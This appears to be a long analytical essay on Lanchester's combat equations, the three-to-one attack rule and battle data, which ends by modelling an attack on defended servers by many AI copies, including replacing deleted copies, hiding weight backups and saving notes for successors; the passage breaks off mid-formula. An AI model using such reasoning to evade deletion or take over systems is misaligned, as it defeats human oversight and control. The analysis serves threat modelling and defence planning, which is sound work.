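The Kursk database covers 15 days of fighting on the southern part of the front in July 1943. It also records which units were fighting on each day, which earlier studies had ignored. Dinges used it to compare three ways of counting the two armies: all combat units, units in contact with the enemy, and units that were fighting. The choice can change which side is larger. On 5 July the Soviets had about 508,000 men in all their combat units and the Germans had 301,000, a Soviet advantage of 1.7 to 1. In the units that were fighting, the Soviets had 85,000 men and the Germans had 248,000, a German advantage of 2.9 to 1.

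Lanchester's equations fitted much better when Dinges counted only the fighting units, as one would expect of equations that assume every unit can reach the enemy. But the exponents still depended on the method:

| How the exponents were chosen | p | q | α | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search, as Bracken did | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Regression on logarithms | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
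| The same, with the best weights for tanks and guns | 0.53 | 1.59 | −0.06 | 0.57 |
| Square law | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Linear law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |

A negative α would mean that adding men makes an army weaker. The linear law has a higher R² than the regressions, even though their exponents could take any value. This is possible only because the regressions minimise errors in the logarithms of the losses, while R² measures errors in the losses themselves.

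The casualty figures also include disease and accidents, and the analysis has only 14 usable days. On one of them, 12 July, the Soviets lost about 19,400 men in the great tank battle at Prokhorovka, roughly twice their losses on a typical day of the German offensive. One such day can shift the whole fit. MacKay's objection to counting a tank as 30 soldiers applies to any weighted total, but the weights made little difference here. The best fit counted a tank as one soldier, and using Bracken's weights only lowered R² from 0.62 to 0.55.

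Pincombe and colleagues looked at the daily ratio of Soviet to German losses. Under the square law, the Soviets should have suffered a smaller share of the losses on days when they had relatively more men in the fighting. They suffered a larger share, with a correlation of 0.70. Pincombe and colleagues conclude that the records support the logarithmic law but neither of Lanchester's laws.

L. R. Speight suggested that commanders create this pattern by sending more men where they expect a harder fight. Pincombe and colleagues doubt this because they think such decisions could imitate the logarithmic law only if the underlying combat followed Lanchester's own laws. They do not rule out the simpler possibility that more units join in and more men are hit on days of heavy fighting. A side's losses would then rise with the number of its men in the fighting, even if enemy fire caused every loss.

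Their most useful finding concerns ammunition. They multiplied the weight of small-arms ammunition that the Germans used each day by the number of Soviet soldiers in the fighting, and the product closely tracked Soviet losses, with a correlation of 0.89. Lanchester's equations assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots, but at Kursk, from day 4 onwards, the amount of ammunition the Germans used had no relation to how many of their soldiers were in the fighting.

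The type of fighting seems to have mattered more than either side's numbers. Lucas and Dinges later divided the battle into four phases: German attacks on prepared defences, German attacks on hasty defences, defence against the Soviet counterattack, and withdrawal. R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws, but it was also 0.8 for a model that ignored the size of both forces and predicted the average loss for each phase.

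I. R. Johnson and MacKay (2011) tested the square law against daily sorties and losses from the Battle of Britain in 1940. Both sides' losses rose roughly in proportion to the number of German sorties and depended little on the number of British ones. This makes sense if the size of the German raids determined how much fighting there was, but it does not support squaring the defenders' numbers.

### What many battles have in common

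Another approach is to compare the totals from many battles. Osipov did this in 1915 and proposed the square law for small battles but an exponent of 1.5 for large ones, because a large army's losses seemed to rise with the square root of its own size. Under the general form of the equations, the ratio of losses depends on the force ratio as follows:

$$\frac{\text{defender's losses}}{\text{attacker's losses}}=\frac{a}{b}\left(\frac{A}{D}\right)^{p-q}$$

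An analyst can plot the logarithm of one ratio against the logarithm of the other. The slope of the line is p − q, and adding 1 gives α. D. Willard did this for battles fought between 1618 and 1905 and found slopes from −0.27 to −0.87, which correspond to values of α between about 0.1 and 0.7. In 1977 Janice Fain repeated the exercise with 60 short engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, in a study that The Dupuy Institute's *TDI Friday Read* reprints. Her slope was −0.594, so α was about 0.4. (Her text assigns a slope of 0 to the square law and 1 to the linear law, but her equation implies the reverse, and the conversion here follows the equation.)

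Fain warned that no straight line fitted her data well, and that a line sloping the other way would not have been much worse. She then replaced the count of soldiers with a "combat power" score that accounted for weapons, terrain, weather and, where the records allowed, morale and leadership. The slope changed to +0.466, which would make α about 1.5. So the same 60 engagements gave a value of α either well below that of the linear law or about halfway between those of the linear and square laws, depending on how she measured strength.

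Hartley's fit to a range of battles gave p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, according to MacKay, who cites it second-hand. The resulting α of 0.7 is at the upper end of Willard's range and agrees with Hartley's preference for a mixture of the logarithmic law (α = 0) and the linear law (α = 1). However, Perry cites a different review that places real attrition between the linear and square laws.

If α were 0.7, doubling an army would multiply its strength by only 1.6. A side outnumbered a hundred to one would need only 25 times the enemy's effectiveness to match it, a quarter of what the linear law requires. An attacker made of many AI copies would therefore gain much less from its numbers than either of Lanchester's laws predicts.

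But the exponent describes how losses differ between battles that commanders chose to fight with different numbers of men, not what would happen if one side in a particular battle received more men and used them all. Large armies often keep many of their men out of contact or attack stronger positions. If an exponent below 1 did measure the effect of adding men, it would imply, absurdly, that dividing an army makes it stronger. With an α of 0.7, sending an army into battle in ten separate groups would double its strength.

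The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, also published a simpler comparison by its president, Christopher Lawrence, in 2009. He plotted force ratios against casualty ratios for 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. He saw mostly noise, and no clear change between the two periods. He takes this as evidence against Lanchester's claim that modern weapons made concentration more valuable. The test is weak, though, because armies in the earlier period already fought largely with muskets and cannon rather than swords.

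### Are the equations meant to forecast battles?

MacKay is not surprised by the poor fits, because the square law describes constant, indiscriminate slaughter, and people in the middle of that rarely keep accurate daily records. Battles with good records are more likely to have been a series of small engagements. He thinks the fitted exponents vary too widely for the general form to be much use in predicting a particular battle. But teachers of military tactics still value the equations, because they make students think about the conditions under which two forces meet.

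Perry makes a stronger defence, arguing that analysts should divide a battle into smaller fights, as Lanchester did with Trafalgar, until every part meets the law's assumptions, and that most analysts skip this step. Fain mentions a study of Korean War battles that supports this. When simulated units had to follow the tactics of the real ones, the predicted casualties were within 1 to 13 percent of the actual figures. But analysts usually learn how a battle divided only after it has happened.

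Perry also warns against inferring how a battle was fought from its exponent. Aimed fire can produce the linear law if finding targets takes most of the time because they are scarce or well hidden. Unaimed fire can produce the square law if the survivors move closer together as their numbers fall, so that each shell remains as likely to hit someone. How easily attackers can find their next target may therefore matter more than whether they aim.

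Some military planners use the equations to forecast. The Dupuy Institute cites the Joint Theater Level Simulation, a US model that uses them to calculate losses in ground combat. The institute argues that nobody should trust such a model to predict future wars when the equations cannot reproduce past ones. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that a numerical advantage matters more when everyone on a side can attack the same targets.

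### Fighting animals and a computer game

Experiments can test that claim more directly, because an experimenter can set the numbers and the battlefield. Biologists became interested in Lanchester's laws after N. R. Franks and L. W. Partridge suggested in 1993 that different ants fight in ways that suit different laws. Army ants attack a nest in a mass, which should favour the side with more ants. Many slave-making ants, which raid nests where the defenders outnumber them, release chemicals that disrupt the defence and turn the battle into a series of duels.

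N. J. R. Plowes and E. S. Adams (2005) put groups of fire ants together in different ratios and measured how fast the ants died. A group's strength was roughly proportional to its size, as in the linear law, rather than to the square of its size, as in the square law. Ants have to touch their enemies to kill them, which limits how many can attack one opponent at a time.

S. J. Lymbery and colleagues (2023) tested whether obstacles reduce the advantage of greater numbers. In the computer game *Age of Empires II*, they pitted a few strong soldiers against varying numbers of weak ones, on open and obstructed battlefields. Open ground favoured the larger army, while obstructed ground favoured the stronger soldiers. They then pitted a constant number of large Australian meat ants against increasing numbers of small Argentine ants, in either a simple arena or one with obstacles. The pattern was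 the same, with fewer meat ants dying in the arena with obstacles. These results support Lanchester's reasoning about the conditions of a fight, but they don't establish that α is exactly 2 in the open.

Numbers also seem to help wild animals win fights, but other factors can outweigh them. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, analysed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses. The number of males and the age of the oldest male had the strongest influence on which group won. Age may matter because old males have fought so often. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews studies of many species and reports that larger groups usually win. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out more, which makes them less likely to win. In the paper's mathematical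 model, the difficulty of coordinating a larger group can cancel its advantage in numbers. Software copies don't have to walk across a territory to help each other, but coordination may still be difficult if they need to share information and agree on a plan.

### Conquests by outnumbered forces

Writers on AI takeover often point to conquests in which a small force defeated a much larger society, such as the Norman conquest of England and the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. In these comparisons, AI systems are the small but more capable side. In Karnofsky's argument they are the large side, so these examples don't directly support his argument.

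Some of the conquerors were less outnumbered than they seem. Historians usually estimate that each side at the Battle of Hastings in 1066 had several thousand men. The Normans were few compared with the population of England, but most of that population never fought them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, but when he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders.

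Francisco Pizarro had only 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, while an Inca army of perhaps 40,000 or more was camped nearby. If both forces had fought in the open under the square law, each Spaniard would have needed to be more than 50,000 times as effective as an Inca soldier to make the fight even. But that army never joined the fight. Pizarro ambushed the emperor in a town square among several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, and then held him hostage. The Inca Empire was also divided by a civil war. Pizarro's success shows that a small force can win by preventing the larger side from using its numbers, but it is almost no evidence of how much those numbers would have mattered in a battle.

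People remember these conquests because they succeeded, which hides how often similar attempts failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Cortés lost hundreds of soldiers in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital. On 22 January 1879, about 20,000 Zulus overwhelmed some 1,800 British and colonial troops spread out in the open at Isandlwana. Later that day, about 150 men at nearby Rorke's Drift held off 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus from behind barricades. The British had the same rifles in both battles and were more heavily outnumbered at Rorke's Drift, but the barricades there limited how many attackers could reach them at once.

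A collection of only surprising victories can show that outnumbered forces sometimes win, but estimating how often they win would require a list of attempts that includes the failures. Willard's and Fain's collections come closer to this because they contain defeats as well as victories. In neither collection was the force ratio a good predictor of which side won.

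## Does an attacker need three-to-one?

Attackers have often won with much less than three times the defender's strength, so three-to-one is not a general requirement. In a large collection of twentieth-century engagements, attackers won more than half of the battles in which their force was only slightly larger than the defender's. The rule is more plausible for a frontal attack on prepared positions in good defensive terrain, when the troops on both sides are equally capable. In that case, three is an estimate of how much the position helps the defender, and it can't be derived from Lanchester's equations.

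### Where the rule comes from

The rule is older than Lanchester's work. In *An Examination of Force Ratios*, Christian (2019) traces it to German doctrine in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, which required a three-to-one advantage over a defender of equal training, equipment and morale. He also cites the military historian Trevor Dupuy's claim that Abraham Lincoln used a similar ratio in 1863 to work out how many troops Washington needed for its defence.

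The US Army first put force ratios into its doctrine in 1955, in a manual for the umpires of training exercises. Umpires were to let a unit advance only if it had a decisive superiority of fire. This meant 3 or 4 to 1 in general, seldom less than 2 to 1, and at least 5 to 1 against defenders behind cover with a clear view. Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute sees no sign of analysis behind these figures. He thinks anonymous writers put them together so that umpires could settle war games.

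Under the Army's 1976 operations manual, defending generals were not to let the enemy outweigh them by more than 3 to 1 at the decisive point, while attackers were to aim for at least 6 to 1. General William DePuy, who was responsible for the manual, wrote in 1979 that army analysts had calculated a ratio of 2.6 from historical battles. According to Christian, DePuy said the Army used 3 because it was "a good round figure".

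### Different rules with the same name

In its simplest form, the rule is that an attacker with at least three times the defender's strength wins and one with less loses. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule*, the US Army now uses a weaker version, in which a defender facing an attacker three times as strong has a 50 percent chance of success. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, instead treat three-to-one as the break-even ratio, at which both sides lose the same fraction of their forces.

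An even chance of winning is compatible with equal fractional losses. Paul K. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, points to detailed German simulations and argues that a fight at three-to-one probably ends in a clear win rather than a stalemate, with each side about equally likely to win.

The versions differ greatly in the casualties they predict. Suppose 3,000 attackers fight 1,000 defenders, who lose 100 men. If both sides lose the same fraction, the attackers lose 300. They lose only about 33 under the Army's umpiring rules of 1958, which set casualties in inverse proportion to combat power. A 1967 rule for armoured units made the two sides' losses equal at three-to-one, so it would give 100. Lawrence compared force ratios with casualty ratios in 628 engagements and found mostly noise, which supports none of these figures. He found only one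 engagement near the point where RAND's version predicts equal fractional losses, and an apparent gap in the data around it. But if Davis is right, a gap there is roughly what one would expect, because when most fights end in a clear victory, few leave both sides with equal fractional losses.

The rule also depends on the size of the area being compared. An army can have three times the enemy's strength at one point of attack but much less than that across a whole theatre of war. In 1941, American planners wanted a two-to-one advantage over the German army in Europe as a whole. They gave up that goal when they worked out that the Allies would need 700 to 900 divisions.

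The same two armies can have different ratios of soldiers, tanks and weighted scores. In Vietnam, US planners first aimed for 10 to 1 against guerrillas, counting each US Army battalion as two Viet Cong battalions and each Marine battalion as three. When they couldn't reach that target even with this weighting, General William Westmoreland lowered it to 3 to 1, reasoning that artillery and air power would make up the difference. Christian found no evidence that anyone had calculated how much they would contribute.

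### Mearsheimer, Epstein and Dupuy

The best-known dispute about the rule concerned whether NATO could stop a Soviet-led invasion of Western Europe without nuclear weapons. In 1982 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in the journal *International Security* that it could. He thought an attacker needed an advantage of between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 to overwhelm a defence, and that the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union and its allies) had no more than 2 to 1 overall. He expected it to reach only about 2.5 to 1 in armoured divisions even on its main lines of attack. Samuel Huntington, another political scientist, replied that three-to-one was a cliché. He argued that surprise, deception and mobility could let an attacker with no great overall advantage gather far more than three times the defender's strength at one point.

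The military analyst Joshua Epstein criticized the rule more broadly in 1988. He objected that it did not specify which units to count, and that no statistical study of past breakthroughs had confirmed it. Christian reports that Epstein also used Dupuy's databases to show that outnumbered attackers had achieved their objectives in half of the engagements studied. Epstein didn't think the rule's place in army manuals was evidence for it, because any commander would rather have more troops and a required ratio helps him ask for them.

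Mearsheimer answered in 1989 that the rule applies only to breakthrough battles, in which the attacker tries to pierce a defended front, and that Epstein had included other kinds. His best argument was that defenders in a breakthrough battle choose the ground, dig in, lay obstacles and aim their weapons at the approaches, while the attackers have to expose themselves. The attackers therefore lose more men than they kill, and without a large numerical advantage they must break off before they get through. He also relied on the long-standing belief in the rule among professional armies, including the American and the Soviet. DePuy's remark about rounding up from 2.6 weakens that part of his case.

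Mearsheimer had questioned Dupuy's data as well, and Dupuy replied that summer. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), the journal's editors then closed the discussion. Dupuy's main objection to the rule was that a bare ratio leaves out too much. He multiplied each side's strength by factors for terrain, defensive preparations, surprise and other circumstances, and took the break-even ratio of the resulting "combat power" to be 1 to 1. Under this method, an attacker might need three times as many men as the defender in one battle and fewer in another. This is more sensible than using a single number for every battle, but an analyst has to choose the factors, and Christian notes that many of them depend on judgement.

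Mearsheimer limited the rule to breakthrough battles, which made it more believable but harder to test. If an attack succeeds at 2 to 1, a supporter of the rule can say the defences were not well prepared. For a fair test, researchers would have to classify the defences before looking at who won.

### What three-to-one means in Lanchester's equations

Under the square law, the break-even ratio is √(b/a), so if that ratio is three-to-one, each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker. A good position can provide this advantage even if the soldiers on both sides are equally skilled. For example, if cover cuts the attackers' rate of hits to a third, and obstacles and open ground triple the defenders' rate, the two effects together give a factor of nine.

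Under the linear law, the defenders need to be only three times as effective. For other values of the numbers exponent α, the factor is 3^α. Two of RAND's computer models used an exponent of about 1.6, which Davis says came from loose fits to historical data and approximate theory. With that exponent, the three-to-one rule implies that the defenders are nearly six times as effective.

German doctrine included the three-to-one ratio more than forty years before Lanchester published, so the ratio did not originate with him. For equally effective sides, both of his laws give a break-even ratio of 1 to 1. They give three to one only if we assume that the defender is nine times as effective as the attacker under the square law, or three times as effective under the linear law. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Erik Davis, 2025), an article in the US Army War College's journal, nevertheless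 claims that the ratio comes from Lanchester's conclusion about massing forces. It cites Paul Davis, but he assumes the three-to-one ratio and uses the square law to work out its implications.

### How concentration lowers the ratio

Paul Davis then asks what ratio the attacker needs across a whole theatre if three-to-one is break-even in each sector. He divides the front into sectors and applies the square law to the battle in each one. The attacker concentrates on a few main sectors and makes only light attacks elsewhere to keep the other defenders in place, so nearly all losses occur in the main sectors.

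Let A and D be the total forces, and let A_m and D_m be the forces in the main sectors. The attackers lose bD_m men per unit of time and the defenders lose aA_m. Dividing by the total forces and setting the two fractions equal gives

$$\frac{A}{D}\times\frac{A_m}{D_m}=\frac{b}{a}$$

The attacker breaks even when its overall ratio times its ratio in the main sectors equals the defenders' advantage in effectiveness, here 9. If both sides spread out evenly, both ratios must be 3 to 1. If the attacker can get 6 to 1 in the main sectors, an overall ratio of 1.5 to 1 is enough.

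For example, let 10,000 defenders hold ten sectors with 1,000 men in each, against about 16,330 attackers. The attackers leave 667 men opposite each of eight sectors and send 5,500 into each of the other two. If each attacker hits one defender every 1,000 hours, and each defender hits nine attackers in that time, the attackers lose 18 men an hour and the defenders lose 11. Both losses are about 0.11 percent of the side's total force. This corresponds to Davis's main case, in which the attacker concentrates on a fifth of the front and the break-even ratio is 1.6. (In his version, both sides also keep a third of their forces in reserve, which doesn't affect the ratio.)

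Although the attacker only breaks even across the theatre, it has well over three-to-one in the two main sectors, where 5,500 men face 1,000 in each. If the fight continued to the end without reinforcements, all the defenders there would die and about 4,600 of the 5,500 attackers in each sector would survive. To match the defenders' fighting strength in those two sectors, the attacker would need only 3,000 men in each, or about 11,330 in total, an overall ratio of 1.13 to 1. An attacker who cares more about breaking through than about relative losses can therefore try with an even smaller overall advantage, at much greater risk.

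Davis's figure varies with the plan. It drops to 1.2 if the attacker concentrates on 15 percent of the front, keeps few reserves and accepts being outnumbered two to one everywhere else. It rises to 1.8 if he attacks 30 percent of the front and keeps more reserves. If the defenders also guess where the attack will come and put 50 percent more men in its path, it reaches 2.1. Estimates of the Warsaw Pact's advantage in the 1980s ranged from about 1.5 to 2.2, which covers most of that range. This helps explain why experts couldn't agree on whether NATO would hold.

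In mobile combat, where neither side fights from prepared positions, the defender may have no advantage, so b/a is about 1. To break even, the attacker then needs the overall force ratio and the ratio in the main sectors to multiply to 1, which it can achieve with a smaller force than the defender's. For an attack on 30 percent of the front, Davis gives an overall ratio of 0.84, with about 1.2 to 1 in the main sectors. With equal reserves, the overall ratio is about 0.9. To keep its fractional losses to a quarter of the defender's, the attacker needs about 1.3 to 1 overall.

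These low ratios depend on the defender responding slowly. If the battle lasts long enough for the defender to commit his reserves and then move troops from quiet sectors, the attacker's local advantage shrinks and he needs a higher overall ratio. Davis thinks moving troops between sectors could take ten times as long as committing the reserves, because of terrain, supply problems or disagreements between commanders. Within a division, a single commander can often shift battalions before the fight is over. The three-to-one rule can therefore hold for battalions and divisions even though 1.5 to 1 is enough for the theatre.

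The attacker also has to hide his preparations. In the 1991 Gulf War, American generals knew that Iraq had not detected the movement of their forces, and their air power would have made it hard for Iraqi troops to respond. Davis concludes that even a much smaller coalition army could have concentrated on a narrow front and broken through.

### What the Dupuy Institute's engagements show

The Dupuy Institute compared force ratios with outcomes in 672 division-level engagements fought between 1904 and 1991, most of them in the Second World War. The last column leaves out 102 engagements, including some in which a large force made only a small, probing attack.

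| Attackers per defender | Engagements | Attacker won | Attacker won, without limited attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 9 | 22% | 25% |
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 77 | 42% | 52% |
| 1.00 to 1.49 | 150 | 55% | 62% |
| 1.50 to 1.99 | 123 | 59% | 66% |
| 2.00 to 2.49 | 56 | 71% | 80% |
| 2.50 to 2.99 | 53 | 83% | 83% |
| 3.00 to 3.49 | 48 | 69% | 70% |
| 3.50 to 3.98 | 30 | 77% | 76% |
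| 4.06 to 5.87 | 66 | 65% | 73% |
| 6.06 to 7.90 | 17 | 88% | 88% |
| 8.20 to 17.87 | 22 | 100% | 100% |

(The institute's rows for the full set add up to 653 engagements, 19 fewer than its stated total.)

Attackers had less than three-to-one in 470 of the engagements in the table and won about 58 percent of them. With three-to-one or more, they won about 74 percent. Attackers with a higher force ratio clearly won more often, but three-to-one was not a threshold. Lawrence concludes that the Army's version of the rule is wrong, because attackers began winning more than half the time at around one-to-one and won about 70 percent of the time at three-to-one.

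The fall from 83 percent (44 wins in 53 engagements) to 69 percent (33 in 48) just above three-to-one may mean little, because groups that small can differ by this much through luck. More surprisingly, the success rate stays at about 70 percent from 3-to-1 to nearly 6-to-1. When a reader asked how attackers could do worse with better odds, Lawrence answered that the outcomes also depend on human factors, air support, terrain, surprise and the mix of forces. He thought separating these effects would take a much larger database.

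### Why attackers won with so few men

Commanders choose which attacks to make. A general with no numerical advantage will usually attack only if he has some other reason to expect success, such as better troops, surprise or a weakly held enemy position. Otherwise he waits, so the database omits attacks that would have failed. Attacks at low ratios therefore succeed more often than they would if commanders launched them at random. Attacks at high ratios can succeed less often than they would at random, because a commander often gathers five times the enemy's strength when he expects a very difficult fight. Both habits would make numerical superiority look less useful than it is.

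In the Arab-Israeli wars, attackers often won without a three-to-one advantage. The Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* covers 51 engagements from these wars. Attackers won 76 percent of the 17 engagements in which they had fewer men than the defender, but only 3 of the 11 in which they had between 3.03 and 5.87 times as many. Israel made 16 of the 17 outnumbered attacks, and the institute attributes the results to the much greater fighting ability of its forces. The only Arab attack at such odds failed. The figures therefore don't show that having fewer men helps an attacker.

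The same problem affects the larger table. Lawrence notes a similar gap in ability between the German and Soviet armies in 1943, when they fought many of the engagements in the database. If the better army often attacks with few men and the weaker one attacks only with many, the combined table understates how much each would gain from extra men. All four failed attacks in the database from the 1991 Gulf War were Iraqi, including one at three-to-one.

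The table is still good evidence against the claim that attackers in general need three-to-one. It is much weaker evidence about Mearsheimer's narrower rule, because it mixes prepared defences with hasty ones, includes armies of very different quality, and counts the men in a whole engagement instead of those at the point of attack. Testing his rule would require a list of frontal attacks by equally capable troops on prepared positions, with the local force ratio in each.

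### How much loss each side will accept

The force ratio needed to win also depends on when each side gives up. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* uses the square law to calculate how effective the defenders must be for both sides to reach their breaking points at the same moment. If the attackers give up after losing a fraction f_A of their force, and the defenders after losing f_D, this happens when

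$$\frac{b}{a}=\frac{1-(1-f_A)^2}{1-(1-f_D)^2}\left(\frac{A}{D}\right)^2$$

If both sides have the same breaking point, the first factor is 1, and three-to-one is again enough against defenders up to nine times as effective as the attackers. If the attackers will accept 30 percent losses and the defenders 50 percent, three-to-one is enough only against defenders up to 6.1 times as effective. Against defenders nine times as effective, the attackers would need about 3.6 to 1, or about 2.5 to 1 if they would accept 50 percent losses and the defenders 30 percent.

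The paper also models chance and finds that a force with a three-to-one advantage can win or lose on either side of this threshold. But its probabilities deserve little weight, because the derivation seems to overstate the role of chance. It adds up the random variation as if each soldier faced the whole force's casualty rate, but counts that rate only once when calculating average losses. As a result, luck matters as much in a large battle as in a small one, which contradicts Kearney and Martin's finding that luck matters less as forces grow. The threshold doesn't depend on this step. Moshe Kress and Israel Talmor had studied the rule in 1999 with a different model of chance, in which units die one at a time, and also found that whether three-to-one is enough depends on the conditions of the battle.

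### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine raises doubts about whether an attacker can still gather a large force in one place. Erik Davis argues that cheap drones now find and strike any concentration of troops well before it reaches the enemy. Attackers have to spread out as they approach, come together briefly to take a position and then scatter again. He still expects numbers to matter at the moment of assault, once the attackers have suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors.

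His article includes no counts of attackers and defenders in particular battles, so it can't show what ratio has been enough to win in Ukraine. But it is relevant to Paul Davis's theatre-level figure of about 1.5 to 1, which depends on the attacker concentrating forces faster than the defender can respond. If drones prevent this, the overall ratio that an attacker needs should move back towards the local one. Drones also threaten defenders who move reserves to the point of attack, so the size of the change is hard to predict.

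### Ground, cover and a line to break

The three-to-one rule makes sense only where the defender holds ground that the attacker has to cross. Each defender can be worth several attackers largely because the attackers are exposed while crossing it. If the attacker can reach the target without crossing such ground, or the two sides meet while both are moving, the defender loses most of that advantage, and Davis's break-even ratio drops to 1 to 1 or below.

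The defenders also need cover that the attackers lack. The British had barricades at Rorke's Drift, but their camp at Isandlwana was open. Preparing a position takes time, so defenders who don't know where or when an attack will come may have to fight without cover.

Finally, there has to be a defensive line to break. The defenders must hold all of it, while the attacker can concentrate on a few places and so turn a small overall advantage into a large local one. In an invasion model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, growth in both forces can help the attacker at first and the defender later, because the line has a fixed length. Where there is no line, an attacker can go around the defenders, and a large total force may not help them.

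AI copies that attack through a computer network do not cross open ground, and trenches would not stop them. The defender may still have an advantage, perhaps a larger one than in any land battle, but the military record gives no reason to expect a factor of three.

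## What would a copy stand for in Lanchester's equations?

An AI copy can take the place of a soldier in Lanchester's equations, as a unit that disables enemy units at some rate and that the enemy can disable. But copies differ from soldiers in ways that change the results. An operator can run fewer copies at higher speed and replace a deleted copy within minutes, so extra copies may do more to shorten an attack than to decide who wins it. A single event can also stop every copy at once, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

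| Term | In a land battle | In an attack by AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Attackers who can fire at the enemy | Copies working against the target at the same time |
| D | Defenders still fighting | What the attack has to disable, such as guarded servers |
| a | Defenders that one attacker hits per hour | Servers that one copy disables per hour |
| b | Attackers that one defender hits per hour | Copies that one defender deletes per hour |
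| α | How steeply strength rises with numbers | The same |

A copy that is idle or busy with other work doesn't count towards A. The results marked "own derivation" below apply the equations in ways that seem to be unpublished, and nobody has tested them against data.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

A general cannot turn ten soldiers into one soldier who fights ten times as fast, but an operator can do roughly that with copies. Let C be the attacker's compute capacity, measured as the number of copies it could run at human speed. If it runs A copies, each gets a speed of s = C/A. Suppose a copy's effectiveness is a₁ at human speed and grows as s to the power β, so that β = 1 means a copy running twice as fast disables twice as many servers per hour. The attacker's strength is then (own derivation)

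$$aA^{\alpha}=a_1s^{\beta}\left(\frac{C}{s}\right)^{\alpha}=a_1C^{\alpha}s^{\beta-\alpha}$$

Many slow copies are stronger than a few fast ones if α is larger than β, and weaker if α is smaller. If α and β are equal, the split makes no difference.

A million copies running at 50 times human speed, as in the AI 2027 scenario, have about as much thinking time as 50 million copies at human speed. With β = 1, the 50 million slow copies are 50 times as strong as the fast ones under the square law (α = 2), and the two groups are equally strong under the linear law (α = 1). If α is 0.7, as in Hartley's fit to historical battles, the fast group is about 3.2 times as strong, though such a low exponent deserves little weight.

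The square law favours slow copies because they give the defender more targets to delete. But speed can also protect a copy if it lets the copy notice the defender sooner and move before the deletion takes effect. If the defender's effectiveness b is inversely proportional to s to the power γ, the ratio of the attacker's strength to the defender's varies as s to the power β + γ − α (own derivation). With β = 1 and γ = 1, doubling the speed doubles both the rate at which a copy does damage and the time it survives, which exactly offsets halving the number of copies under the square law.

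β depends on the task. It is below 1 if a copy spends much of its time waiting for something that computing power can't speed up, such as a slow website or a reply from a person. If a copy at human speed spends half its time waiting, running it 50 times as fast less than doubles its output. Less computing power is wasted if the operator lets other copies use the chips during the wait. Speed matters more when a task has a deadline. If a break-in takes five hours at human speed and the defender changes the passwords every hour, no number of human-speed copies working separately will finish in time, but one copy running ten times as fast will finish in half an hour.

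Real hardware also makes the exchange between number of copies and speed uneven. Chips usually produce more tokens in total when they serve many copies together than when they run a few at top speed, so an attacker that chooses speed loses some of its capacity.

### Replacing deleted copies

Lanchester's equations treat every loss as permanent. An operator who still has the weights and the hardware can start a new copy for each one the defender deletes. If restarting takes almost no time, the number of copies stays at K, the most that the hardware can run. The defender's losses are then constant, and the attack succeeds after a time T (own derivation):

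$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-aK\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{D}{aK}$$

The defender's effectiveness, b, does not appear in the result. Suppose 100 copies attack 50 servers, each with its own security program that deletes copies, and each copy disables one server every 100 hours on average. Then K = 100, a = 0.01 per hour and D = 50. Together the copies disable one server an hour, so they finish after 50 hours.

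If each server deletes one copy every ten hours (b = 0.1), the defenders win an ordinary square-law battle. Their strength is 0.1 × 50², or 250, against the attacker's 0.01 × 100², or 100, and about 39 of the 50 servers survive. If the attacker replaces its losses, all 50 servers are down after 50 hours, having deleted about 125 copies. If the servers deleted copies ten times as fast, they would delete about 1,250 but still all be down after 50 hours.

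Doubling the number of copies only halves the time needed to defeat the enemy. When losses don't matter to the attacker, spreading the enemy's fire over more units doesn't help, so the only benefit is the extra damage those units do.

If restarting a copy takes τ hours, about bDτ copies are missing at any moment (own derivation). With b = 1 and a restart time of six minutes, that is 5 of the 100 copies at the start. To keep all 100 out of action, each server would have to delete a copy every three minutes. A defender can therefore gain as much from slowing restarts as from deleting copies faster.

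The new copy also has to be able to continue the work. The calculation assumes that a copy is equally likely to succeed in any hour, however long it has been working, so nothing is lost when another copy takes over. If each server instead needed 100 hours of unbroken work, almost no copy would ever finish with b = 1, because copies last only about two hours at first. An attacker can avoid this by saving each copy's notes where its replacement can read them, but the defender may be able to find and delete the notes too.

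The defender may also repair servers, which is a form of reinforcement, and MacKay mentions reinforcement as a simple extension of Lanchester's equations. If the defender restores r servers an hour, the attack takes D/(aK − r) hours and succeeds only if aK is greater than r (own derivation). In the example, restoring one server every two hours doubles the time to 100 hours, and restoring one an hour stops the attack from ever succeeding. Against a defender who restores one an hour, 200 copies would again finish in 50 hours. So when the defender can make repairs, the number of copies can determine whether the attack succeeds as well as how long it takes.

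To weaken the attacker permanently, the defender has to remove something that a restart doesn't restore. Seizing half the hardware halves K and doubles the time. Closing the security hole that the copies use can reduce a to zero, even if every copy is still running. The weights are harder to remove because they are files, and the attacker can start again from one hidden backup.

### When one event stops every copy

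A common-mode failure is one event that disables all copies together. For example, a data centre loses power, a cloud company closes the account that pays for the copies, or an administrator revokes the password they all use. Suppose such an event is equally likely in every hour, at a rate of h per hour, and the attacker can't recover from it. The chance that the copies keep running for T hours is e^(−hT). With restarts, T is D/(aK), so the chance of success is (own derivation)

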